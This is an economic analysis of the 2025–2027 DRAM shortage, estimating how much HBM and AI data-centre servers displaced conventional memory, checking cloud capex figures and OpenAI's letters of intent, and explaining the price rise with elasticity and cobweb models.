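The figures for 2025 to 2027 come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (June 2026). The 2024 figures come from separate forecasts, Wu's for wafers and TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) for bits, so the table gives no ratio for that year.

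The last column is calculated from the other two. In 2026, 22 wafers of HBM supply 9 units of memory, or 2.44 wafers per unit, while 78 conventional wafers supply 91 units, or 0.86 wafers per unit. HBM therefore uses 2.85 times as many wafers per unit. Rounding alone could move that ratio anywhere between 2.6 and 3.1, so the apparent rise since 2025 may not be real.

This is only a partial check on Micron's figure, because TrendForce may have worked out the bit shares from its own assumptions about die size and yield. The comparison also covers all conventional DRAM, including DDR4 from old lines that fit fewer bits on a wafer. The ratio would be higher against DDR5 alone.

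Samsung gave similar figures in September 2026, when Kim Taewoo, an executive vice-president, told Reuters that HBM would take nearly 30 per cent of wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20 per cent. Both 金融界, in *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成，称或限制传统DRAM供应* (2026), and 卜, in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*, report this as the share for all DRAM makers together, not for Samsung alone. 卜 also cites a Korean newspaper's estimate that Samsung's own HBM production will rise from about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 250,000 in 2027.

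Wafer counts for each company give roughly the same answer. Estimates that TrendForce collected in September put Samsung and SK hynix at 150,000 to 200,000 HBM wafers a month each, and Micron at about 100,000 by the end of 2026, for a total of 400,000 to 500,000. Wu's figure of 250,000 wafers, or 14 per cent of the total, implied that the whole industry's total was about 1.8 million wafers a month in 2024. HBM would now take 22 to 28 per cent of that, or somewhat less if total capacity has grown since. These counts often measure how many wafers a company's via-making tools can handle, which may be more than the company actually processes.

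### What ten more wafers of HBM cost

In a hypothetical industry with 100 wafers, where a conventional wafer holds one unit of memory, a trade ratio of 3 means that an HBM wafer holds a third of a unit.

| | 20 HBM wafers | 30 HBM wafers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 80 | 70 | −12.5% |
| HBM | 6.7 | 10 | +50% |
| All DRAM | 86.7 | 80 | −7.7% |

Buyers of conventional memory lose 10 units, while AI companies gain only 3.3. The 50 per cent rise in HBM is realistic, since TrendForce forecast in August 2026 that HBM bit shipments would grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027.

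When makers move ten wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM, conventional DRAM loses the output of those ten wafers, however many wafers each unit of HBM takes. 卜 misapplies that ratio in writing that the squeeze on conventional DRAM could be two or three times as large as the change in HBM's share of wafers. The ratio determines how much HBM the makers get in return, and so how many wafers they have to move to meet a given order. Out of 100 wafers, ten units of HBM take 30 at a ratio of 3 but 40 at a ratio of 4, which would cut conventional output from 70 to 60.

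The example so far leaves out the move to newer process nodes. Micron (2025) said its newest node, 1-gamma, fits 30 per cent more bits into a given area than the previous one. If a third of conventional wafers moved from the previous node to 1-gamma in a year, average output per wafer would rise by 10 per cent.

| Yearly gain per wafer | Conventional output with 30 HBM wafers | Share of the 10-unit loss recovered | Output if HBM had stayed at 20 wafers |
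|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 0% | 80 |
| 5% | 73.5 | 35% | 84 |
| 10% | 77 | 70% | 88 |
| 15% | 80.5 | 105% | 92 |

A 14.3 per cent gain from the better process would restore conventional output to its old level. Buyers would still have 12.5 per cent less conventional memory than if HBM had stayed at 20 wafers, because the better process would have raised output in that case too. Buyers want more memory every year, so a return to last year's output would leave a shortage.

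Micron expects these gains to shrink. In its *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, Mehrotra said new nodes were bringing slower growth in bits. The gains matter more than usual because makers are reserving much of their new wafer capacity for HBM. According to 许's *高盛存储专家会*, a TrendForce analyst at a Goldman Sachs event in October expected most of Samsung's additional wafers in 2027 to go to HBM, leaving its conventional DRAM to grow mainly through node changes.

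### Server memory takes wafers one for one

When a maker moves ten wafers from PC memory to DDR5 for AI data centre servers, PC buyers lose ten units of memory, server buyers gain ten, and total output stays the same. The trade ratio for HBM doesn't apply here, but laptop buyers lose just as much as if the wafers had gone to HBM.

Makers had good reason to make this switch. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of 64-gigabyte server modules has earned more than a wafer of HBM since early 2026. Micron's shipments are consistent with the switch. In the quarters it reported in December 2025 and June 2026, it shipped slightly more DRAM overall, but its mobile and PC division shipped fewer bits of memory.

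Micron expected data-centre bit shipments in 2026 to be more than double those of 2024. Its figures for the whole industry, growth in the low 20s per cent in 2025 and slightly more in 2026, imply that total DRAM bits rose by about half over the same period. If data centres took 40 of every 100 bits in 2024, which is an assumption and not a published figure, they would take at least 80 out of about 150 in 2026. That would leave at most about 70 for everyone else, up from 60.

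Going by TrendForce's shares of 5 and 9 per cent, HBM would account for about 8.5 of those 40 extra units for data centres, and conventional memory for the other 31.5. At a trade ratio of 3, the extra HBM would use as many wafers as 25.5 units of conventional DRAM. HBM would then be about a fifth of the extra bits but 45 per cent of the extra wafers. With a starting share of 30 or 50 per cent instead of 40, HBM's share of the extra wafers would be 54 or 38 per cent. Either way, server DRAM puts about as much pressure on PC memory as HBM does.

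### Could HBM alone explain the shortage?

HBM was taking wafers well before prices rose. In May 2024, TrendForce expected it to use 35 per cent of the most advanced DRAM wafers by the end of the year, and warned that giving HBM priority could leave too little DRAM. Six months later there was a glut. Demand for other memory was weak, so displacement on that scale did not cause a shortage.

The later increases in HBM's share of wafers were also fairly small. It rose from 18 per cent at the end of 2025 to 22 per cent at the end of 2026, which cut conventional DRAM's share from 82 to 78 per cent, a relative loss of about 5 per cent. Measured from the end of 2024, the loss is about 9 per cent. The planned rise to 30 per cent in 2027 would reduce conventional DRAM's share by another 10 per cent in one year, the largest drop so far.

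More efficient production and additional wafers outweighed these losses. If total bit shipments grew by about 23 per cent in 2026, in line with Micron's estimate, and HBM's share of bits rose from 8 to 9 per cent, conventional DRAM supply still grew by roughly 22 per cent. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) forecasts a 24 per cent increase in total bits for 2027, which would allow conventional DRAM to grow by about another fifth. Conventional supply grew while its price soared, so HBM cannot have caused the shortage by itself. Much of the extra demand must have been for conventional memory, most likely for servers.

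HBM still made the shortage considerably worse. If HBM's share of wafers had stayed at its end-of-2024 level of 14 per cent, makers would have had about 10 per cent more wafers for conventional DRAM by the end of 2026. How much this would have lowered prices depends on how readily buyers cut back when memory gets more expensive.

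## Order and spending figures for AI data centres

The factory figures suggest that servers took most of the extra conventional memory. Cloud companies' orders and spending are more direct evidence of that demand, and what AI systems do with so much memory helps explain them.

### What AI systems use memory for

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read many or all of the weights for each token, so they need to be in very fast memory. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. Nvidia's B300 processor carries 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, according to the research group Epoch AI, so a model of that size needs at least four B300s just to hold its weights. The older H200 carried 141 gigabytes.

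The model also keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation, to avoid recalculating them each time it adds another. This store is called the KV cache, for "key-value", because the model saves two sets of numbers, keys and values, at each layer of its calculation:

cache size = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

In a model with 80 layers, each with 8 parallel key-value heads, every head stores a key and a value for each token. If each key and value has 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, a token takes 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 33 gigabytes, and a hundred at once take 3.3 terabytes. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own key-value cache, so memory use grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations. Engineers can compress the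 cache or move idle parts of it out of HBM, but those parts then take up server DRAM or solid-state drives.

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use other software along the way, add to both kinds of demand. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) explains that agents replace single questions with continuous cycles of requests. They also run code and search files on CPUs, the ordinary processors that use conventional DRAM. AI servers used to have one CPU for every eight AI processors. TrendForce found that the ratio was moving towards at least one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two.

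Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that CPUs were "just as important as GPUs" (the main type of AI processor) for running agents. Micron described separate racks of CPUs for controlling agents and running their programs. SK hynix had noticed a similar change by October 2025, with customers spreading AI work from specialised servers to general-purpose ones, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*.

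### The memory in one rack

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 B300 AI processors, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM, for a total of about 20.7 terabytes. The rest of the 37 terabytes that TechRadar reported is LPDDR5X. The last column shows how much conventional DRAM makers could have produced from the wafers used for both, at a trade ratio of 3.

| Memory | Amount in the rack | Conventional DRAM forgone |
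|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 20.7 TB | 62 TB |
| LPDDR5X | 16.3 TB | 16 TB |
| Total | 37 TB | 78 TB |

The rack holds as much memory as about 2,300 laptops with 16 gigabytes each, but making that memory uses enough wafer capacity to supply about 4,900 of those laptops. These figures exclude the separate CPU and storage racks.

### What the cloud companies are spending

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on buildings and equipment that last for years. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the four largest spenders:

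| Company | January plan for 2026 | October plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

The same four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. They have not given totals for that year, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase.

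TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) covers nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms. TrendForce expects them to spend at least $886.7 billion in 2026, about 90 per cent more than in 2025, and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. The growth rate implies roughly $467 billion for 2025.

Microsoft has reduced the $190 billion capex plan it announced in April twice, neither time because of lower demand. According to CFO Dive, the figure fell to $175 billion in July because new accounting rules at the company moved some data-centre leases out of capex. It later fell to $170 billion because of late deliveries of capacity that Microsoft rents from other firms.

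Total capital spending is a poor measure of memory orders because it includes buildings and power equipment and rises when prices do. Spending on AI chips is a better measure for the period before the price jump. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the components in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. HBM prices were not rising sharply then, so most of that growth probably came from more and better memory. The estimate excludes CPUs, storage and everything else around the chips.

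### Does memory take 47 per cent of the budget?

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published on 25 August, estimates that DRAM and NAND flash together will take 47 per cent of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. SemiAnalysis's April estimate for 2026 was much lower, at 30 per cent, up from about 8 per cent in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026).

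The next table applies TrendForce's percentages to its spending figures for the nine companies and compares the result with its May forecast for the whole memory market.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $887bn | $1,300bn |
| Spent on memory | $417bn | $884bn |
| Spent on everything else | $470bn | $416bn |
| World memory sales | $889bn | $1,280bn |
| The nine companies' share of those sales | 47% | 69% |

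By late August TrendForce had raised its growth estimate for 2026 from 90 to 98 per cent, which would add about 4 per cent to the 2026 spending figures. Gartner (2026) forecasts smaller memory sales of $837 billion in 2026 and $1,076 billion in 2027. With those sales, the nine companies' share would be 50 per cent in 2026 and 82 per cent in 2027.

The figures for 2026 are possible but leave little room for other spending. Nine companies would be paying for nearly half the world's memory, although smaller AI clouds, governments and ordinary businesses also buy server memory. Google spent about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking in the third quarter, and the rest on data centres. If memory took 47 per cent of the budget, only 18 per cent would remain for processors and networking. Microsoft spent roughly three-quarters of its capital expenditure on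 short-lived equipment, so the same share for memory would leave about 28 per cent for the rest of that equipment.

Chen (2026) calculated in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia than it did one year* that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent in the June quarter. That includes the memory inside Nvidia's products, so it partly overlaps with the 47 per cent. Even allowing for that overlap, little is left for Google's own AI chips, other companies' CPUs and the network.

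Most of the $417 billion memory bill reflects higher prices. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue in 2026 to be 4.03 times its 2025 level, while Micron expects industry shipments to grow by a little over 20 per cent. Together, these forecasts imply that revenue per bit will rise to about 3.3 times its 2025 level. The same firms' forecasts for NAND imply a rise to 3.2 times. At 2025 prices, the $417 billion of memory would have cost about $126 billion. Higher prices would then account for the other $290 billion or so, which is a third of the nine companies' total budget and more than two-thirds of its growth since 2025.

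The companies themselves attribute much smaller amounts to higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending, or 13 per cent, to higher component prices. Amazon raised its budget by $20 billion, 9 per cent of the new total, because of memory prices, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. Its construction schedule did not change, so the extra money apparently bought no extra capacity. Meta raised its forecast by $10 billion, and Index.vn reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed most of the increase to component costs, "particularly memory pricing".

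These amounts can fit TrendForce's estimate if the companies were comparing prices with their earlier budgets instead of with 2025, as Amazon clearly was. If memory makes up 47 per cent of Amazon's $220 billion in spending, or $103 billion, a $20 billion overrun means prices were 24 per cent above its plan. TrendForce's forecast for the first quarter was too low by almost as much. If memory makes up 30 per cent, prices were 43 per cent above plan, which is also believable in such a year.

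Microsoft did not give the baseline for the $25 billion. Memory makes up about 19 per cent of its budget if that sum is the full cost of prices rising to 3.3 times their 2025 level, or about 46 per cent if it is the cost of prices running 40 per cent above plan.

Timing explains much of the gap between the TrendForce and SemiAnalysis estimates. In April SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to "more than double" in 2026. If prices rise to 3.3 times their earlier level instead of doubling, the memory that took 30 per cent of the original budget would take about 41 per cent of a larger one. SemiAnalysis also found that Nvidia pays well below the market price for DRAM, so an estimate that values all memory at ordinary contract prices would be too high. A figure of around 40 per cent for 2026 fits the evidence better than 30 or 47.

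The 68 per cent for 2027 is much harder to believe. The nine companies' memory spending would rise by $467 billion, more than the $391 billion by which TrendForce expected the whole market to grow, so everyone else would have to spend less on memory in a year of high prices. The cloud companies would also have to spend 11 per cent less on everything other than memory while expanding faster. If they all spent 35 per cent on data centres, as Google did in the third quarter, the buildings alone would take more than the 32 per cent left after memory.

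TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise by 70 to 140 per cent in 2027, so its market forecast from May may be out of date. TrendForce also suggests that cloud companies might raise their budgets further or put less memory in each system. Either response would bring memory's share below 68 per cent, so the figure is more useful as a sign of how hard it would be to afford the current plans at the expected prices. The four companies that Fitzgerald tracks had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the year to September 2026, down 70 per cent from a year earlier.

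### Data centres' share of memory output

CSIS cites estimates that data centres will use 50 to 70 per cent of all memory chips produced in 2026. It does not explain whether that means bits, chips or money, or whether it includes NAND. Other figures have a clearer basis:

| Figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 2026 | HBM and standard server modules, in DRAM bits | 51% |
| Micron, March to May 2026 | Its two data-centre divisions, in revenue from DRAM and NAND | 61% |
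| Calculated above, 2026 | Nine cloud companies, in DRAM and NAND spending | 47% |

TrendForce's figure of 51 per cent is the best starting point for estimating the supply of PC memory, because it is measured in bits and covers the whole industry. However, it understates data centres' total share of DRAM because it leaves out LPDDR. The GB300 rack has 0.79 terabytes of LPDDR5X for every terabyte of HBM. HBM makes up about 9 per cent of all DRAM bits, so if every AI processor came in a rack like this one, LPDDR would add about 7 percentage points, bringing the share to 58 per cent. Many AI servers instead use ordinary server modules, which TrendForce already counts, so the true share is probably between 51 and 58 per cent.

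Data centres' share of revenue can be higher than their share of DRAM bits because they buy expensive products. Micron's 61 per cent covers only one company and includes solid-state drives. Data centres might account for 70 per cent of some makers' revenue, but the published figures do not support that estimate as a share of DRAM bits.

### Who got the extra memory

The earlier wafer calculation assumed that data centres took 40 of every 100 DRAM bits in 2024. Based on Micron's growth figures, those 100 bits would become about 148 by 2026. If data-centre shipments doubled over that period, the supply left for other buyers would rise by 13 per cent. If data centres had started with a 50 per cent share, that supply would fall by 4 per cent, and with a 48 per cent share it would stay the same.

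Data centres' 2024 share can be calculated from the 2026 shares. At a 2026 share of 51 per cent, data centres took 75.5 of the 148 bits. If that was double their 2024 amount, they took about 38 in 2024. Micron wrote "more than double", so the table also includes a 2.2-fold increase.

| Data centres' share in 2026 | Growth since 2024 | Implied share in 2024 | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
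| 51% | 2.0 times | 38% | +16% |
| 51% | 2.2 times | 34% | +10% |
| 58% | 2.0 times | 43% | +9% |
| 58% | 2.2 times | 39% | +2% |
| 70% | 2.0 times | 52% | −8% |

PC, phone, car and other buyers together probably got slightly more memory in 2026 than in 2024. They got less only under the 70 per cent estimate. Even in the best case, their supply grew by 16 per cent over two years, or about 8 per cent a year, while total output grew by more than 20 per cent a year. With growth of 2.0 times, data centres took between 79 and 89 per cent of the additional bits.

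A two-year total can also obscure a loss near the end of the period. Falling shipments from Micron's mobile and PC division suggest that other buyers may have gained in 2025 and then lost some of that gain.

Some of the data centres' growth was not due to AI. Micron expected shipments of traditional servers to grow by a mid-teens percentage in 2026, and Microsoft listed replacing old servers among the uses for its limited supply. HBM is the part clearly due to AI, but on TrendForce's figures it made up only about 17 per cent of the additional output. The rest of AI's contribution is included in the figures for server DRAM. It was probably large, since Micron and TrendForce both attribute much of the new demand for CPUs to agents, but neither separates servers that run agents from those that run other business software.

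### OpenAI's letters of intent

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix covering memory for Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. SK hynix said at the time that OpenAI's request was more than twice the world's HBM capacity, measured in wafers. HBM used about 18 per cent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, so the request amounted to more than 36 per cent of all DRAM wafers.

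The makers cannot have supplied anything close to that by late 2026. HBM for all customers took up only about 22 per cent of wafers. When SK hynix discussed the letter, it had already settled its 2026 HBM supply with its main customers, and it said that its DRAM and NAND capacity for the year was practically sold out. A letter of intent records a plan to buy and usually does not oblige either side to complete the sale. OpenAI will also get some of its memory through Oracle and other cloud companies, whose orders already appear in the spending figures.

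The letters did not start the price rise, since DDR4 prices had been rising since April, but they may still have made the autumn panic worse by frightening other buyers. A PC maker that read about one customer wanting over a third of the world's DRAM wafers had good reason to order early. The timing fits, as TrendForce sharply raised its price forecast four weeks after OpenAI and SK hynix signed, though it attributed the change to growing orders from cloud companies.

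### Hoarding and double ordering

Buyers who expect a shortage can make it worse by buying more chips than they currently need, or by ordering the same chips from several suppliers and planning to cancel the surplus. Makers then see more demand than exists.

The evidence for hoarding is strongest among PC companies and traders. Lenovo admitted to stockpiling, and distributors sold off some of their stocks in the spring of 2026. Microsoft's Windows sales suggest that PC makers also built up stocks of finished machines or parts. In April Microsoft expected their high inventories to fall during the quarter, but in October it reported that inventories were still high and that Windows revenue from PC makers had fallen 27 per cent, partly because they were using up stock. Some of that stock may date from the rush to replace PCs when support for Windows 10 ended, so memory was not necessarily the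 only reason for it.

Cloud companies have committed huge sums to future purchases. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's share at $811 billion in August. By the end of September, Google's purchase commitments had reached $924 billion, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. These commitments run for several years and cover much more than memory, so they show how far ahead companies are ordering but don't measure how many chips are sitting unused.

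There is better evidence that cloud companies were installing the memory they bought. Micron found that customers were slowing the growth of memory in each server so they could ship more servers, which would make little sense if they had large unused stocks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even a $220 billion budget would not provide enough capacity to meet demand, according to Fortune (2026). SemiAnalysis concluded that the big cloud companies would spend more if they could get enough processors and memory.

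Double ordering is harder to detect, because a duplicate order looks like a real one until the customer cancels it. Contracts that require deposits and payment for a fixed volume make double ordering expensive, but not every buyer has one. The order cuts of late 2026 are therefore important evidence of how much of the demand was real.

Even modest stockpiling could have mattered. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) puts the DRAM shortfall in 2026 at only 1 to 2 per cent. If buyers together added a week's supply of memory to their stocks during the year, they would raise annual demand by 1.9 per cent, about as much as the shortfall.

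## Economic models of why a small shortfall multiplied the price

A shortfall of 1 or 2 per cent can multiply a price by four or five if makers cannot quickly increase output and buyers hardly cut back as the price rises. Two simple models help explain this, one for the months after a shortage begins and one for the years it takes to build a fab.

### The short-run formula

In the short run, output is nearly fixed. If buyers want more memory than makers can supply at the old price, the price has to rise until enough of them buy less or give up. How far it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a constant, e, then:

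price multiple = (quantity available ÷ quantity wanted at the old price)^(−1/e)

Suppose buyers want 100 units at the old price and makers can supply only 90. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.3, the price rises to 0.9^(−1/0.3), or 1.4 times its old level. If e is 0.1, it rises to 0.9^(−10), or 2.9 times. The next table gives the multiple for other shortfalls.

| Shortfall at the old price | e = 0.3 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.07 |
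|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.07 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 9.3 | 24 |

When elasticity is low, a small error in forecasting demand causes a large error in forecasting price. If e is 0.1, a forecaster who underestimates demand by 2 per cent will underestimate the price by about a fifth. TrendForce's price forecast for the last quarter of 2025 was too low by roughly that much.

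TrendForce's estimate of a 1 to 2 per cent shortfall in 2026 doesn't fit this formula. A 2 per cent gap would multiply the price by 4.5 only if e were about 0.013, which would mean that doubling the price cut purchases by less than 1 per cent. The estimate more likely measures the demand still unmet at current prices, after many buyers have already cut back. The gap in the formula is the one at the old price, which must have been much larger.

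### Published estimates of the elasticity

Estimates of the elasticity of demand for DRAM are scarce. The most careful one, from *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2008), is 3.03, based on quarterly data from 1974 to 2004. With that elasticity, a 10 per cent shortfall would raise the price by only 3.5 per cent, so the estimate looks useless for the present shortage.

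Siebert and Zulehner used two-stage least squares because price and quantity affect each other, so comparing them directly can't separate buyers' behaviour from makers'. They first predicted the price from factors that mainly affect supply, such as the price of silicon, the number of firms and the industry's accumulated output. They then measured how purchases changed with the predicted price, allowing for economic growth and the price of SRAM, a faster and more expensive type of memory.

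The elasticity is high because it applies to one generation of chips at a time. A buyer who finds one generation too expensive can often move to the next, and the equation doesn't include the prices of other DRAM generations. Siebert's later paper, *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (2010), argues that makers allow for this competition between generations when they decide how much to produce. In 2026 DDR4 and DDR5 were both expensive, so buyers could save little by switching. The estimate also draws on three decades in which cheaper memory created new uses for it, which happens much more slowly than buyers respond to a sudden shortage.

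The 2017–18 price rise gives a rougher estimate, but for the whole market. Design & Reuse's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* reproduces figures from the research firm IC Insights: the price per gigabit rose 47 per cent in the year to January 2018, while growth in bits sold averaged 13 per cent. The big three regarded about 20 per cent as normal growth, according to Evertiq. The formula can be turned round to give the elasticity:

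e = −ln(quantity sold ÷ quantity wanted at the old price) ÷ ln(price multiple)

If buyers would have taken 20 per cent more at the old price, e was −ln(1.13 ÷ 1.20) ÷ ln(1.47), or 0.16. If they would have taken 25 per cent more, e was 0.26. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much buyers would have taken at the old price.

An elasticity of 0.16 is much closer to the value needed to explain the present rise, though still a little high. At this elasticity, a 4.5-fold rise in revenue per bit would require a shortfall of 21 per cent.

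*DRAM Pricing*, an older white paper from the chip company Tezzaron, also supports a low short-run figure. It observes that the number of bits sold grows every year while revenue swings wildly, and concludes that the volatility is "not in the demand, but in the price".

### How phone and PC buyers responded

Sales of phones and PCs fell sharply in 2026. The market research firm IDC has revised its forecasts for the year several times:

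| IDC forecast for 2026 | Phones shipped | PCs shipped | Average phone price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | −12.9% | −11.3% | |
| August | −16.7% | | +27.6% |
| December | −14% | −13.9% | +28.7% |

The February figures come from IDC (2026), the August ones from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), and the December forecast from *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Counterpoint estimates almost the same fall in phone shipments, 13.9 per cent, according to *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (IANS, 2026).

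The smaller fall in IDC's latest phone forecast may not signal a recovery. In October IDC noted that some phone makers had raised production plans because they expected parts to be even scarcer in 2027, and in December it cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones.

IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone shipments fell 22 per cent from a year earlier, to 255.3 million, while memory costs rose to about 4.5 times their old level. These third-quarter results imply an elasticity of 0.17. The full-year forecast implies 0.13 if DRAM revenue per bit rises 3.3-fold in 2026, as expected.

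Both figures count phones, not memory, and Counterpoint found that phone makers were also cutting the memory in each model. If phones in the third quarter had 5 per cent less memory than they would otherwise have had, the elasticity rises from 0.17 to 0.20. But IDC found that other important components had become expensive too, so memory did not cause the whole fall in sales. The PC figures have a similar problem, because the end of support for Windows 10 had probably inflated sales in 2025.

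PC and phone manufacturers can remove only so much memory from their devices. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that most PCs and phones already ship with the least memory users expect. So besides cutting memory, manufacturers have raised prices and dropped their cheapest models.

The cheapest phones account for more than the whole expected decline in phone shipments. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025 and that IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Total shipments should fall by less, from 1.27 billion to 953 million, so IDC must expect sales of phones above $200 to rise slightly. Some of those phones will be models that used to sell for less than $200, such as one whose price goes from $190 to $220.

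The loss of cheap phones also raises the average price, even if no model's price changes. The average was about $455 in 2025, and IDC expects it to reach $682 in 2027. Phones under $200 made up 42 per cent of sales in 2025 and should make up 19 per cent in 2027. If those phones cost $150 on average, all other phones averaged about $676 in 2025. Changing only the shares would raise the overall average by about $121, to $576, which is about half of the expected increase. The average price is therefore a poor guide to how much more a given phone costs.

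IDC says many other buyers are keeping their phones longer as higher prices reach the shops. They may buy as soon as prices ease, which would slow any fall. But CSIS cites the American retailer Best Buy, whose customers still seemed undeterred and were buying the laptops they needed.

People who build PCs can also buy second-hand DDR4, which requires no new wafers and doesn't appear in shipment figures. This option is limited because DDR4 modules don't fit motherboards designed for DDR5, and new DDR4 kits rose in price nearly as fast as DDR5 kits.

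### Why consumers yield before cloud companies

Nobody wants memory for its own sake. They want a phone, a laptop or an AI service that needs it. If each device needs a fixed amount of memory, and its manufacturer passes on the full cost, then:

elasticity for memory = memory's share of the device's price × elasticity for the device

If memory is 10 per cent of a phone's price, and a 1 per cent rise in phone prices cuts sales by 1.5 per cent, the price elasticity of demand for memory is 0.15. This is in line with the figures for 2026.

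The elasticity rises above 0.15 as memory takes a larger share of the device's price. If memory costs $10 of a $100 phone and its price rises to 4.5 times its original level, it costs $45 of a $135 phone, or a third, and the elasticity is 0.5. CSIS puts DRAM at up to 30 per cent of input costs for phones and laptops, so consumers should cut back more in response to further price rises than they did to the first ones. This may partly explain why price rises slowed in late 2026.

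Cloud companies fit this explanation less well. Memory makes up perhaps 40 per cent of their capital spending, at least as large a share as in a phone, yet Amazon raised its budget instead of building less. The difference must come mainly from what they expect to earn.

Suppose a company buys a rack of AI computers for $3 million, including $300,000 of memory, and expects it to bring in $5 million after running costs. If the price of memory quadruples, the rack costs $3.9 million and the company still makes a profit of $1.1 million. Without the memory, it can't use the other $2.7 million of equipment. The same price rise adds $120 to the cost of making a $600 laptop with $40 of memory. If the manufacturer was making $30 on each laptop, it has to charge more or stop making them.

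CSIS likewise concludes that higher prices are not a binding constraint for the largest companies. But their demand depends on the $5 million they expect from the rack. If they expected only $3.5 million, the rack would still be worth buying at the old memory price but would lose $400,000 at the new one. Cloud companies can therefore respond strongly to news about AI revenue even when they barely respond to the price of memory.

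Contracts also protect AI customers from the shortage, so other buyers have to absorb all of it. IDC estimates that AI customers have already secured about half of the available memory capacity through long-term agreements and orders, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

Suppose data centres and all other buyers each want 50 units at the old price, but makers can supply only 90. If data centres get all 50 of theirs, the other buyers get 40, which is 20 per cent less than they wanted. At an elasticity of 0.15, the price rises to 4.4 times its old level. A 10 per cent shortage across the whole market is therefore enough to explain the rise in revenue per bit.

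This agreement is partly circular, because the 0.15 comes from the same shortage. The order and shipment figures provide a separate check. Buyers other than data centres probably got 2 to 16 per cent more memory in 2026 than in 2024. Assuming they would have wanted 15 per cent more each year at the old price, they were 12 to 23 per cent short in 2026.

### Building with a delay

High prices encourage makers to build, but TechInsights says new fabs usually open three to five years later. If makers base their decisions on the current price, they can keep ordering new capacity long after they have ordered enough. Economists call the simplest version of this a cobweb model, after the pattern that price and output trace on a graph.

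In the next example, demand at the normal price jumps from 100 to 110 units and the elasticity is 0.1. Makers order 5 units of capacity each year that the price is above normal, and each order takes three years to arrive. Demand starts growing again in year 8.

| Year | Wanted at the normal price | Capacity | Price multiple | Capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 110 | 100 | 2.6 | 5 each year |
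| 4 | 110 | 105 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 115 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 7 | 110 | 120 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 8 | 115 | 120 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 9 | 120 | 120 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 125 | 120 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 11 | 130 | 120 | 2.2 | 5 |

The price returns to normal in year 5, but two more orders for new capacity are still on the way. By year 7 the price is 58 per cent below normal. Makers keep producing because they have already paid for the fabs and gain little by leaving them idle. They also stop ordering, which causes the next shortage. To meet demand in year 10, they would have to order in year 7, when prices are lowest.

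Makers seem to have made that second mistake before the AI boom. SemiWiki, an industry website, argues that they invested too little during the last slump and then lacked the capacity for both HBM and a normal recovery.

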